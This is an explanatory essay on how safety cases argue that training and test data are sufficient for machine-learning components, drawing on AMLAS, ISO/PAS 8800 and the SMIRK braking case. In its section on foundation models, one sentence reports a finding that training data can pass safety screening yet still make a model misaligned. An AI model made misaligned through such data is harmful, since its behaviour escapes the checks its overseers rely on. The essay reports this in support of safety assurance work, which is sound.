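# Data sufficiency, relative completeness and confidence arguments in machine learning safety cases

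## What a safety case asks of training and test data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control all have standards or regulations that require one (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses what safety cases should look like for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

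A claim of safety has very little content unless it states where and for what the system will be used, because a pedestrian detector that is safe enough at walking pace in a warehouse may be lethal on a motorway. The word "acceptably" in the definition means that somebody has decided how much risk is tolerable, for instance by comparing the system with an existing one or with a careful human driver.

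When a component has learned its behaviour from examples, part of the safety argument has to be about those examples. No dataset contains everything the component will meet in use, and safety engineers can't fully solve this problem. They have responded by claiming less than complete coverage and stating exactly how much less.

### How the argument fits together

The structure of a long argument is hard to follow in prose, so many engineers draw it using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The reference for GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal". A "strategy" describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, and a "solution" points to a piece of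 evidence, such as a test report. Other elements record the context in which a claim applies, the justification for a choice, and the assumptions.

This small example combines fragments from the standard and applies them to an imaginary factory press. The top goal is "The press is acceptably safe to operate". The strategy below it is to argue that the designers have eliminated every hazard. A context box beside the strategy refers to the list of hazards they identified, and the assumption attached to the strategy is that this list contains all credible hazards. Each hazard on the list has its own goal. The goal for hazard H1 has a solution below it, the fault tree for H1, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause H1.

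SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so nothing in the diagram supports the assumption that the hazard list is complete. If the list omits one hazard, the top claim fails even if every fault tree is flawless. The central difficulty with data is the same, because a claim supported by photographs of every listed weather condition fails if the list omits a condition.

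SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument doesn't make it true. A line from two smaller goals up to a larger one records the author's assertion that the two, if true, are enough to establish the larger. This lets readers identify exactly which step they disagree with.

### The operational design domain

For automated vehicles, the "given environment" of a safety case is the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which a system is designed to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary of automated driving, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE. The definition covers restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, an ODD could begin with "dual carriageways in daylight, with no more than light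 rain".

An ODD is a design decision. BSI has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions where the vehicle will drive, and notes that these may include conditions outside the ODD. So the ODD limits what the safety case must claim about the system's performance, but the camera can still capture conditions outside it.

### Why data become safety evidence

With conventional software, engineers write a detailed specification, programmers turn it into code, and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Machine learning largely removes the specification. According to Paterson and colleagues, representative datasets replace it.

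The mathematics of supervised learning makes the substitution plain. Developers begin with a training set of $n$ pairs,

$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots, (x_n, y_n),$$

where each $x_i$ is an input and each $y_i$ is the correct output for it. They suppose that some unknown function $f$ produced the outputs, so that $y_i = f(x_i)$, and they search for a function $h$ that approximates $f$. The hope is that $h$ will also be right about inputs outside $T$. For a camera, one input might be a single high-definition frame, which is 1920 × 1080 pixels in three colour channels, or about 6.2 million numbers. Nobody knows how to write down the rule that takes those numbers to "stop sign, half hidden by a hedge". (If they did, they could program it and skip the learning.) Whatever the developers want the model to do with half-hidden signs, they convey mostly through pictures of half-hidden signs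 and the labels on them. A gap in the pictures is then something like a missing page in the specification.

Engineers also need data to check the finished model. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that most such models are largely opaque, so an assessor can't inspect one to see whether it meets its safety requirements. Mathematical proof helps in some cases, but Paterson and colleagues report that current proof techniques don't scale to many of the networks in industrial use. Much of the checking therefore relies on testing, which depends on the quality of the test inputs.

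Gaps in training data and test data cause different problems. If the training pictures contain no heavy rain, the detector may perform badly in heavy rain. If the test pictures contain none either, testing will not reveal the problem before the detector is used in those conditions.

For this reason Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call for three separate datasets:

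- Development data are for building the model. They include both of the sets that machine learning practitioners usually call "training" and "validation" data.
- Internal test data are for the developers' own tests. With them the team compares candidate models and decides whether to go back and try again.
- Verification data are for an independent check, and the model meets them only after the development team has judged it fit for release.

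The people who build the model must not see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues argue that developers who know about a particular failing picture can always find a model that gets it right, but this doesn't show whether the model can handle the general kind of failure the picture represents. Keeping the data hidden is meant to preserve their value as a sample of that kind of failure.

The verification set also differs in content, because its collectors look for realistic ways to break the model and favour combinations that are rare in ordinary driving. One example in the guidance is a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Paterson and colleagues say that the verification set need not be balanced or complete, since it will tend to over-represent hard cases. A score on such a set therefore does not estimate how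 often the model will fail on the road, where hard cases are less common.

### Giving up on absolute completeness

No team can collect data on every situation a system might face. The environment is open, so a car may meet something on the road that nobody thought to photograph. Many of the things that vary, such as the angle of the sun, are continuous and so have infinitely many values. Even if engineers divide each one into a few levels, the number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues take 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cases without counting glare or a dirty lens.

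Safety cases therefore rest on weaker claims, and three matter most. Sufficiency is the claim that the data are good enough for developers to build a model that meets the stated safety requirements and for engineers to check that it does. Relative completeness is the claim that the data cover every item on a stated list of hazards or attributes (the ways in which inputs vary, such as rain or glare), regardless of what the list omits. The third claim is that the engineers know what gaps remain and have grounds for accepting them. They can set out those gaps and grounds in a separate confidence argument about how far the main argument should be believed.

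### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Two documents shape most of what follows. AMLAS is the York guidance of February 2021, and its name abbreviates "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems". It takes a team through six stages:

1. Settle which safety requirements of the whole system fall to the machine learning component.
2. Restate those requirements in terms that a learned model can meet and an engineer can measure.
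3. Specify, collect and validate the data.
4. Train the model and choose among the candidates.
5. Verify the chosen model independently.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for project details. The completed patterns together make up the component's safety case. The team can return to earlier stages as it learns more. For example, if verification finds that the component fails in fog, the team may have to collect more data in fog or reconsider its requirements.

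AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. Its top-level pattern includes an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right ones, which the team has to defend in the safety case for the whole system. The guidance mainly covers "off-line" supervised learning, in which training ends before the component goes into use. In the 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues add that they have in mind traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the process to systems that learn by trial and reward.

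AMLAS is guidance, with no legal force of its own. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers it on the method's home page at York, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, along with a prototype software tool from May 2022 that assembles the safety case as a team works through the stages.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of ISO document that is not a full International Standard, and it applies to safety-related systems using AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, including requirements on how a team manages its datasets. It does not specify in detail which properties of a product or process would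 make the remaining risk acceptably low because, according to the introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends two other standards for AI, and relies on them for the analysis of the vehicle's hazards. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous because the sensor or the specification was inadequate for the situation. Which of the three standards a team needs depends on the product. Skoglund and colleagues found ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for an AI component that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A function that relies on a camera also needs ISO 21448.

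The 2024 edition of ISO PAS 8800 is still the published one, but ISO lists it as due for revision into an International Standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO added two projects for a new ISO 8800 series to its work programme. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. The detailed demands on training data may well end up in one of those later parts, though neither project description specifies this. A companion report from DIN, the German standards body, has been in preparation since June 2026 under the title *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

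### The road-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for BSI by one of the originators of AMLAS, brings the two documents together in a worked example. It follows a road sign detector through a single pass of development. The detector takes video frames from a camera on an automated vehicle, draws a box around each sign it finds, and labels the sign's type. Other software gathers these results over many frames, combines them with information from other channels, and decides what the vehicle should do.

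The most important requirement concerns stop signs. Safety engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable for the whole vehicle. To turn this into a requirement for the component, they consider how many stop signs the vehicle will pass, how many frames the decision software needs before it can respond, and how far away a fast vehicle with poor grip must start braking. The resulting Safety Requirement 1 is that the component must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.

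At a steady 30 miles per hour, a vehicle covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second (an assumed figure) would record about 180 frames in that time, and the detector could fail in nine of them and still meet the 95% requirement. The wording also allows the 95% to apply to all frames pooled together, which is worse because a detector could then pass by detecting nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and missing the other one entirely. Paterson and colleagues use the same example and write "any stop sign", which suggests that the 95% applies to each sign separately. The two readings call for different test data, since only the stricter, per-sign reading requires testers to record which frames belong to which sign.

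There are two companion requirements. The detector must report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place real ones within 1.2 metres of their true position. (At 30 frames a second, 1% would still be a phantom stop sign every three seconds or so, which is tolerable only because the decision software can wait for several frames to agree.) Hawkins then folds all three into a single figure that developers can compute, the mean average precision. This is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how closely its boxes fit. For stop signs it must be at least 0.90, and it must stay there as six features of the environment vary:

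| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

A cell combines one level from each row, such as heavy rain, no fog, no glare, normal light, and a clean, unobstructed sign.

The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of traffic sign, but the vehicle is intended for roads in the United Kingdom. Signs not used on British roads must be removed, and whoever writes the safety case must argue that the remaining images are good evidence for a country where people drive on the left rather than the right. The developers set aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing, and people who took no part in development assemble the verification set.

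The example is not a real product's safety case. Hawkins calls the list of features simplified and says that the example leaves some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 unaddressed. A full development would repeat the loop many times. After a bad verification result, the developers might keep the data as they are and change the requirement, so that the vehicle need only operate up to a certain level of fog.

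## Sufficiency for stated requirements

A dataset can only be sufficient for a particular requirement. The same images may be ample for finding stop signs in dry daylight but far too few for finding them in heavy rain. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) face the same issue in a safety case for a neural network that predicts blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's glucose and doses insulin accordingly. They mark the places in the argument where the team has to decide whether the network serves one patient or a whole population. A year of one woman's readings might be plenty for predicting her own glucose within the permitted average error, but would be close to useless for the requirement that the predictor work for patients of different ages and sexes.

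The word "sufficient" also covers two different jobs, since data can be enough to build a good model or enough to catch a bad one. A little notation keeps these apart. Let $S$ be the stated safety requirements, $D$ the development data and $A$ the training method, so that $A(D)$ is the trained model. The development data are sufficient for building if

$$P(A(D) \text{ meets } S) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

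where the probability reflects the chance elements in training, such as random starting weights, and $\alpha$ is the risk of a bad model that the team will tolerate. The verification data $V$ are sufficient for checking if, for every model $h$ that the team might realistically produce and that violates $S$,

$$P(h \text{ fails on } V) \ge 1 - \beta.$$

Here the randomness comes from which images the collectors happened to gather, and $\beta$ is the tolerable risk of passing a bad model. Hawkins and colleagues don't quantify either risk in the data stage of AMLAS. They leave the team and its reviewers to judge what is "sufficient".

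### The AMLAS data argument

The AMLAS pattern for data has a top claim, a strategy and two claims beneath it:

- G3.1, the top claim, is that the data behind the model's development and verification are sufficient. It covers the development, internal test and verification data together.
- S3.1, the strategy, is to argue from a written list of data requirements.
- G3.2 is that the data requirements are sufficient, meaning that data which satisfy them make it possible to create a model that meets the safety requirements. The evidence is a document called the data requirements justification report.
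- G3.3 is that the data satisfy the data requirements. The evidence is the results of the team's checks on each dataset, and a log of how the team collected and processed the data gives the context.

Both lower claims have to hold. A team's data could meet the requirement that every image be in colour and still be inadequate, because that requirement is too weak. A team could also write excellent requirements and then fail to meet them.

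In G3.2, Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can't guarantee a model that meets its safety requirements, and they ask only that the data "enable" one. This seems right, because two training runs on the same images give two different models, and a developer who picks an unsuitable network or stops training too early will get a bad detector even from excellent images.

Taken literally, "possible to create" is a very weak requirement, because a lucky training run could produce a good model even from poor data. The building formula is a more useful reading of G3.2. It requires that a good model be the likely result of the training method the team plans to use. On that reading, nobody can judge the data without knowing the training method, and a team that switches networks has to reassess the claim.

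### From a missed stop sign to a data requirement

In the road-sign example, the hazard is that the vehicle misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Safety Requirement 1, the 95%-of-frames requirement, addresses that hazard for the component. For the model, Hawkins replaces it with Machine Learning Requirement 1, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and Machine Learning Requirement 2, the same minimum across the six listed features. Data Requirement 5 then requires the team to have samples of every viable combination of the features' levels.

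As it stands, meeting the machine learning requirement doesn't guarantee that a detector meets Safety Requirement 1. For a single class of sign, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds). Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs and never raises a false alarm. Its precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and then drops to 0, so the area is 0.90 and the detector passes. If each test frame shows one stop sign within 80 metres, the detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, but Safety Requirement 1 allows only 5%. Hawkins says that a team must justify its threshold against all three vehicle-level requirements. Without that justification, data that is sufficient for the machine learning requirement could still be insufficient for the vehicle.

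The example has five data requirements, and they cover the four kinds in AMLAS:

| Kind | Requirement in the example | How the team meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera; every sign shown exists on UK roads | The camera differs but has the same resolution and comparable performance; the team removes signs not used in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Labellers receive training; the team checks a random sample |
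| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of images | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed signs |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of the six features has samples | The team finds too little heavy rain and adds synthetic images |

Relevance requirements keep unsuitable data out of a dataset. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a rule on camera position that excludes aerial views of a road. Removing foreign signs also filters out unsuitable data, but it can't add British signs that don't appear on German roads.

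Accuracy is how closely the data, including its labels, matches the truth. If a detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the labellers need to know which part of a person counts as the position. One rule in the guidance is to record the edge of the body nearest the roadway.

Balance is about proportions, and equal numbers per class are not always enough. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Counting sick and healthy patients would not have revealed this. A team can also improve the balance by changing what it counts, as the road-sign team did when it merged wildlife warnings. Merging them is harmless if the vehicle should slow down in the same way for every animal, but otherwise it loses a distinction the vehicle needs.

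Completeness concerns coverage of the listed conditions. Of the four kinds of requirement, as worded in the example, only completeness would rule out an empty dataset. The relevance and accuracy requirements apply to "all" images, so a dataset with no images meets them trivially, and it meets the balance requirement because it has the same number of images of every sign. Even Data Requirement 5 sets no minimum number of samples per combination. A dataset much too small to train a detector could therefore satisfy all five requirements, so the case for G3.2 has to include some argument about quantity.

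A single list of requirements also can't serve all three datasets. In the 2021 guidance, the team checks each dataset for relevance, completeness and balance. But verification data are meant to over-represent hard cases, so a good verification set with many scenes of fog at dusk would fail Data Requirement 4 by design. A separate list of requirements for verification data would be a sensible fix. AMLAS already has a separate claim for these data in its verification stage (G5.9 in the 2025 version), which puts the checking formula into words: the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of a safety requirement in the operating context.

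### What can go into the justification report

Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis for the data requirements justification report, but give little detail on either. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed justifying data criteria "from a safety perspective" as an open question.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case that includes a worked example of expert review. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case uses a Fagan inspection, a formal method for reviewing documents that dates from 1976, as its justification report. Each reviewer first read the data specification alone, from an assigned perspective. The reviewers met two weeks later to compare findings, and afterwards checked the corrections to the document. A parallel inspection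 of the system requirements led to two new ones, that the detector must cope with pedestrians of any size and with pedestrians of any appearance.

The team also used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remained unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so perhaps she found half of all the faults. The total would then be 20, of which the two have found 16, leaving 4. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. SMIRK's reviewers all worked in automotive research and development and came from the project's partner organisations, so faults that people in that field commonly overlook would be missing from every list and from the estimate.

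Learning curves are more direct evidence. The team trains the same network on growing portions of its data and plots the error on held-back images. In an invented example, the road-sign detector misses stop signs in 12% of frames after training on 10,000 images, 8% after 20,000 and 6% after 40,000. The improvement halves with each doubling of the data. If this continues, 80,000 images will bring the error to 5%, and the curve will level off at 4%. This supports the claims that 80,000 images are enough for Safety Requirement 1 and that no quantity of similar images would meet a limit of 3%. However, the curve shows only an average. If one frame in 200 has heavy rain, the detector could miss every sign in heavy rain and add only half a percentage point to the error.

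Sample-complexity theory seems to offer something better, a guarantee before any training. In its simplest form, it concerns a finite set $H$ of possible models whose answers are either right or wrong. If a model from $H$ gets all $n$ training examples right, its true error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

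SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. At 32 bits each, they have $2^{240{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln |H|$ is about 166 million. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, the formula gives about 3.3 billion images, thousands of times the size of the whole SMIRK dataset. Yet the detector does well in its simulator, so the bound is far too loose to show how much data the detector needed.

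Tighter bounds exist, but they also assume that training examples are drawn independently from the conditions of use, which is a more serious problem. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so they are not independent. The road-sign team collects its images in Germany for a vehicle in Britain. To meet its balance and completeness requirements, it also discards speed signs and adds synthetic rain, and each step takes the data further from a random sample. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so it has the same weakness with rare conditions as the learning curve.

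### How SMIRK argued it

Borg and colleagues believe that their safety case for SMIRK is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its originators. Paterson and colleagues mention another full application, by the York group that created AMLAS, to a wildfire alert system whose main hazards are a missed emergency and a false report. SMIRK is easier to examine because its code, data and safety case are public.

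When radar indicates that a collision with an object is less than four seconds away, a detector of the YOLO family (which Hawkins also uses for road signs) checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The operational design domain covers only a rural road on a clear day with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

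There are 20 data requirements, most of them adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues deliberately took out the word "sufficient" where the earlier requirements had used it, and put in specifics, such as distances from 10 to 100 metres. This is a real improvement. A data requirement that contains the word "sufficient" merely postpones the question. (Hawkins's first data requirement, that images be "sufficiently representative", has this fault.)

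Scripts then generated the data. Eight human figures each went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points, which makes 4,928, and simple shapes such as spheres and cubes supplied another 100. The verification data gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
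| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The complete system meets all three limits, though the detector alone doesn't. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the system braked every time and avoided a collision in 23.

Borg and colleagues divided the data by human figure, so the development data contain two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, but no child or road worker. The dataset as a whole meets the requirement that the images represent all types of pedestrian in the design domain, but the development data do not.

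This probably weakened the anomaly detector. On the verification data, it rejected 2,762 pedestrian images that the main detector had got right, and 2,546 of them showed the road worker. The most likely explanation is that he looked too unlike anyone in the training data, although the woman in the verification set was also new and only 13 of the rejected images showed her. The same development data were enough for the main detector but less adequate for the anomaly detector.

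The complete system found only 805 (78%) of the 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, another weakness that the pooled figures don't show. The 93% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so the data still count as sufficient for the stated requirement.

Borg and colleagues report that the simulator has barely any variation apart from moving clouds, and that nothing appears unless somebody scripts it. The development data therefore contain hardly any examples of things that are not pedestrians, only empty scenes and some cylinders. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write data requirements for such negative examples in simulated data. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle, but they expect the data stage to be one of the two stages that would change most.

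### The charge of circularity

Suppose a team has no real justification for its data, but its model passes the tests. The team can then argue that the data were sufficient because they produced a satisfactory model. This argument fully satisfies the literal wording of G3.2, since an actual model proves that a model is possible. But the data claim follows from the test results, so it gives anyone who doubted the tests no new reason to believe that the system is safe.

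Independent verification data address part of this objection. A pass on internal test data is weak evidence because developers compare many candidate models on those data, and the one they select may have scored well partly by chance. The verification data remove that advantage because they are not used in the selection. Engineers from another company, who had not helped build the model, led SMIRK's verification.

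A model can pass on verification data because it is good or because the test was too easy, and the score alone doesn't show which. Evidence that the test was hard enough has to come from elsewhere, such as how the collectors chose the images and what they knew about difficult conditions. SMIRK's verification images came from the same simulator as its training images, with the same clear sky, so a flaw in how the simulator draws people would affect both sets.

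So the objection holds against a building claim that rests only on the final result, but not against a checking claim, which no model's success could establish. A building claim can also add confidence if reviewers assess it before testing and on other grounds. Suppose the data argument convinces them that the detector has a 90% chance of being good. Suppose too that the verification set catches a bad detector 80% of the time and never fails a good one. After a pass, the chance that the detector is bad is $0.02/0.92$, or about 2%. If they had started at 50%, it would be $0.10/0.60$, or about 17%. These figures are invented, but the data argument has roughly this role in AMLAS, where it supports confidence in the claim that the model meets its requirements.

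All of this takes the requirements as given. SMIRK's figure of 93% began as an illustrative number in AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues first checked it with a feasibility analysis. That analysis shows that a detector can reach 93%, but it doesn't establish that a car with that detector is safe enough.

### Inherited weights and foundation models

The data argument for the road-sign detector leaves out some of the data that shaped the model. To save time and computing, Hawkins's team starts from a network used in an autonomous truck and continues training it on the road-sign images. They argue that the driving scenes are similar enough for the old weights to be close to the ones the new detector needs. That may well be true, but they make this argument in the model-learning stage, and the three datasets that G3.1 covers do not include the truck's images.

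The images used to train the truck's network can still affect safety. Continued training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new images, so it does little to change behaviour that those images rarely exercise. In a condition with few new images, such as heavy rain, the detector may still behave much as the truck's network did. If the new vehicle is a car, the truck's camera probably also sat higher, and the relevance example in AMLAS concerns camera height. If the truck's developers used a public collection of road images, some of those images could also appear in the verification set. The detector's weights would already reflect them, although its developers would never have seen them.

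Borg and colleagues avoided the problem by training SMIRK's detector from scratch, which is practical for a small network in a simple world. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* suggests another approach. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because the system's own actions determine what it experiences. For example, a vehicle that never enters an unsafe zone during training learns nothing about getting out of one. The paper therefore replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, but keeps the justification report and the four kinds of requirement. Accuracy now requires the simulator to reproduce real dynamics, completeness requires it to cover the operating environment, relevance requires simulated inputs to match those of the real system, and balance requires the training plan to encourage exploration and return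 to earlier situations where appropriate. The same considerations apply if the team later continues training on a physical vehicle. The argument therefore covers all the training that produced the weights. A team that adopts a truck's network could ask for the truck's data records and make the same kind of argument.

Showing that training data meets stated requirements is rarely practical with a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of text or images so that others can adapt it to many tasks. A team that adapts a language model with image input to read road signs may document its own few thousand pictures thoroughly, but it usually can't inspect the far larger collection behind the original weights. It therefore can't check that collection for relevance or accuracy, or rule out overlap with its verification set. Even full access would not be enough, because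 Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Hawkins's team uses generative AI to produce the missing images of rain and glare, so part of the evidence for Data Requirement 5 also depends on the generator's unexamined training data. The team inspects a random sample of the generated images. A person can tell whether the rain looks convincing, but not so easily whether it blurs a stop sign as real rain would on this vehicle's camera.

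## How ISO/PAS 8800 and other rules word the demand on data

When the road-sign team found too few images of heavy rain in its dataset, it made more with generative AI. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team that corrects a shortage like this also has to work out what caused it, which safety requirement it could violate, and how to prevent or reduce the danger.

### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 organises this work as a "dataset lifecycle". Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe its six phases:

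1. Requirements: the team derives what the data must contain from the AI safety requirements and the input space.
2. Design: it plans how to collect or generate the data, and what to record about each item, such as the weather.
3. Implementation: it collects, generates and labels the data.
4. Verification: it checks that the data meet the requirements from the first phase.
5. Validation: it checks that the data suit their intended use.
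6. Maintenance: it monitors and updates the data once the system is in operation.

The input space is everything the component may receive. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, which describes the scenes in front of the camera, and a syntactic part, which describes the form of the input, such as image size and resolution. The semantic part is an operational design domain that follows the structure of ISO 34503.

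Verification and validation here check the data themselves, whereas AMLAS uses verification data to check the model. Suppose the team requires 500 images of heavy rain and generates them. Counting them is verification, and the dataset passes. But if the generator draws streaks in the air and leaves out the drops that collect on a real lens, a detector trained on those images may still fail in a storm. Validation should reveal the omission if the team has real rain images for comparison.

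Hawkins also lists the mandatory requirements of the data clause. Safety analyses must identify possible dataset insufficiencies (defects or gaps that can lead to a violated safety requirement) and their root causes. The dataset requirements must address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures that prevent them, mitigate them or both. The lifecycle must also allow repeated revision, because safety requirements change and some insufficiencies appear only after release.

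Different root causes need different remedies. If the recording cars stayed in the garage on wet days, the team could send them out in the rain. If labellers marked heavy rain as medium, the images already exist and only the labels need correcting. Adding synthetic images would hide the labelling error, because the count of heavy-rain images would look sufficient while the labels stayed wrong.

The last mandatory requirement is traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, stress that the link must work in both directions. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and so must recognise whether the car is on one. Its accuracy may vary by at most 2% between urban, suburban and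 rural areas, and between dry and wet roads. A team tracing that safety requirement to the data would find that it needs images labelled by area and road surface. If the team started instead from a data requirement, such as one for images of tunnels, it might find no corresponding safety requirement. In that case, either the tunnel images are unnecessary or a safety requirement is missing.

The evidence consists of four work products: the lifecycle, the outputs of its phases, the safety analyses and a specification of the dataset requirements.

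### Nine properties of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the team to identify which data properties matter for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine from the standard and add that a project may need others. The middle column of the table below shows how each one applies to the road-sign detector.

| Property | For the road-sign images | Nearest AMLAS requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Boxes fit closely around the signs | Accuracy |
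| Correctness | A stop sign has the label "stop" | Accuracy |
| Completeness | Images and their metadata cover the input space and the dangerous scenarios | Completeness |
| Representativeness | The mix of scenes resembles the mix on British roads | Relevance |
| Independence | Test images don't come from the same sources as training images | None of the four, but AMLAS has separate rules for verification data |
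| Integrity | No image or label has become corrupted | None |
| Temporality | The signs are of current design | Relevance, in part |
| Traceability | The team knows where each image and label came from | None of the four, but AMLAS has a data log |
| Verifiability | A reviewer can check the other properties | None |

The table has no row for balance, the remaining AMLAS requirement. Balance can conflict with representativeness, because a dataset with equal numbers of every road sign does not match the proportions a driver meets.

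Independence is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the road-sign images come from video with 30 frames of each physical sign, and the team randomly sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. Each test image has 29 near-copies, and the chance that none of them is in the development data is $0.2^{29}$, practically zero. The internal test would partly measure how well the detector has memorized particular signs. Keeping all frames of a sign in the same set would help, and keeping whole streets together would be better. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the training and test data revisit the same places. Mapping methods scored significantly worse once the researchers separated the data by location.

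### Completeness and representativeness

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 means that every required data element, including metadata, is present and that the data covers the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the input. Their examples of incomplete data are a set with few images of nearby obstacles and a set with no night scenes for a vehicle that will drive at night.

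The mention of safety-critical scenarios matters in practice because such scenarios can occur outside the operational design domain. In the hands-off driving example, the danger arises on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one. That road is outside the domain, so a dataset could cover the whole domain without containing any pictures of the road.

Representativeness, in its usual statistical sense, is about proportions. Let $L$ be the list of conditions, $n_c$ the number of images showing condition $c$, $n$ the total number of images, and $p_c$ the share of condition $c$ in actual driving. For conditions that don't overlap, completeness relative to the list requires

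$$n_c \ge k \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } L,$$

where $k$ is some minimum number, and representativeness requires

$$\frac{n_c}{n} \approx p_c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } L.$$

These two conditions are hard to meet together when something is rare. Suppose one frame in 2,000 shows a half-hidden sign in heavy rain. A representative set of 52,000 images would contain about 26 such frames. If the team wants 200, it can collect 400,000 images in natural proportions, or it can add 174 of the rare frames, which would make them nearly eight times too common.

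An advantage of representativeness over completeness is that a random sample can achieve it without anyone having thought of every condition in advance. A large random sample of frames from the vehicle's future roads would have roughly the right proportions even for features that nobody put on the list. However, it would contain very few rare cases, and the team can't draw such a sample from German roads.

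### What the wording leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set $k$ or specify how close "$\approx$" has to be. It covers the design of metrics and thresholds for safety requirements but leaves their values to each project. Hawkins doesn't say how many images of heavy rain would be enough.

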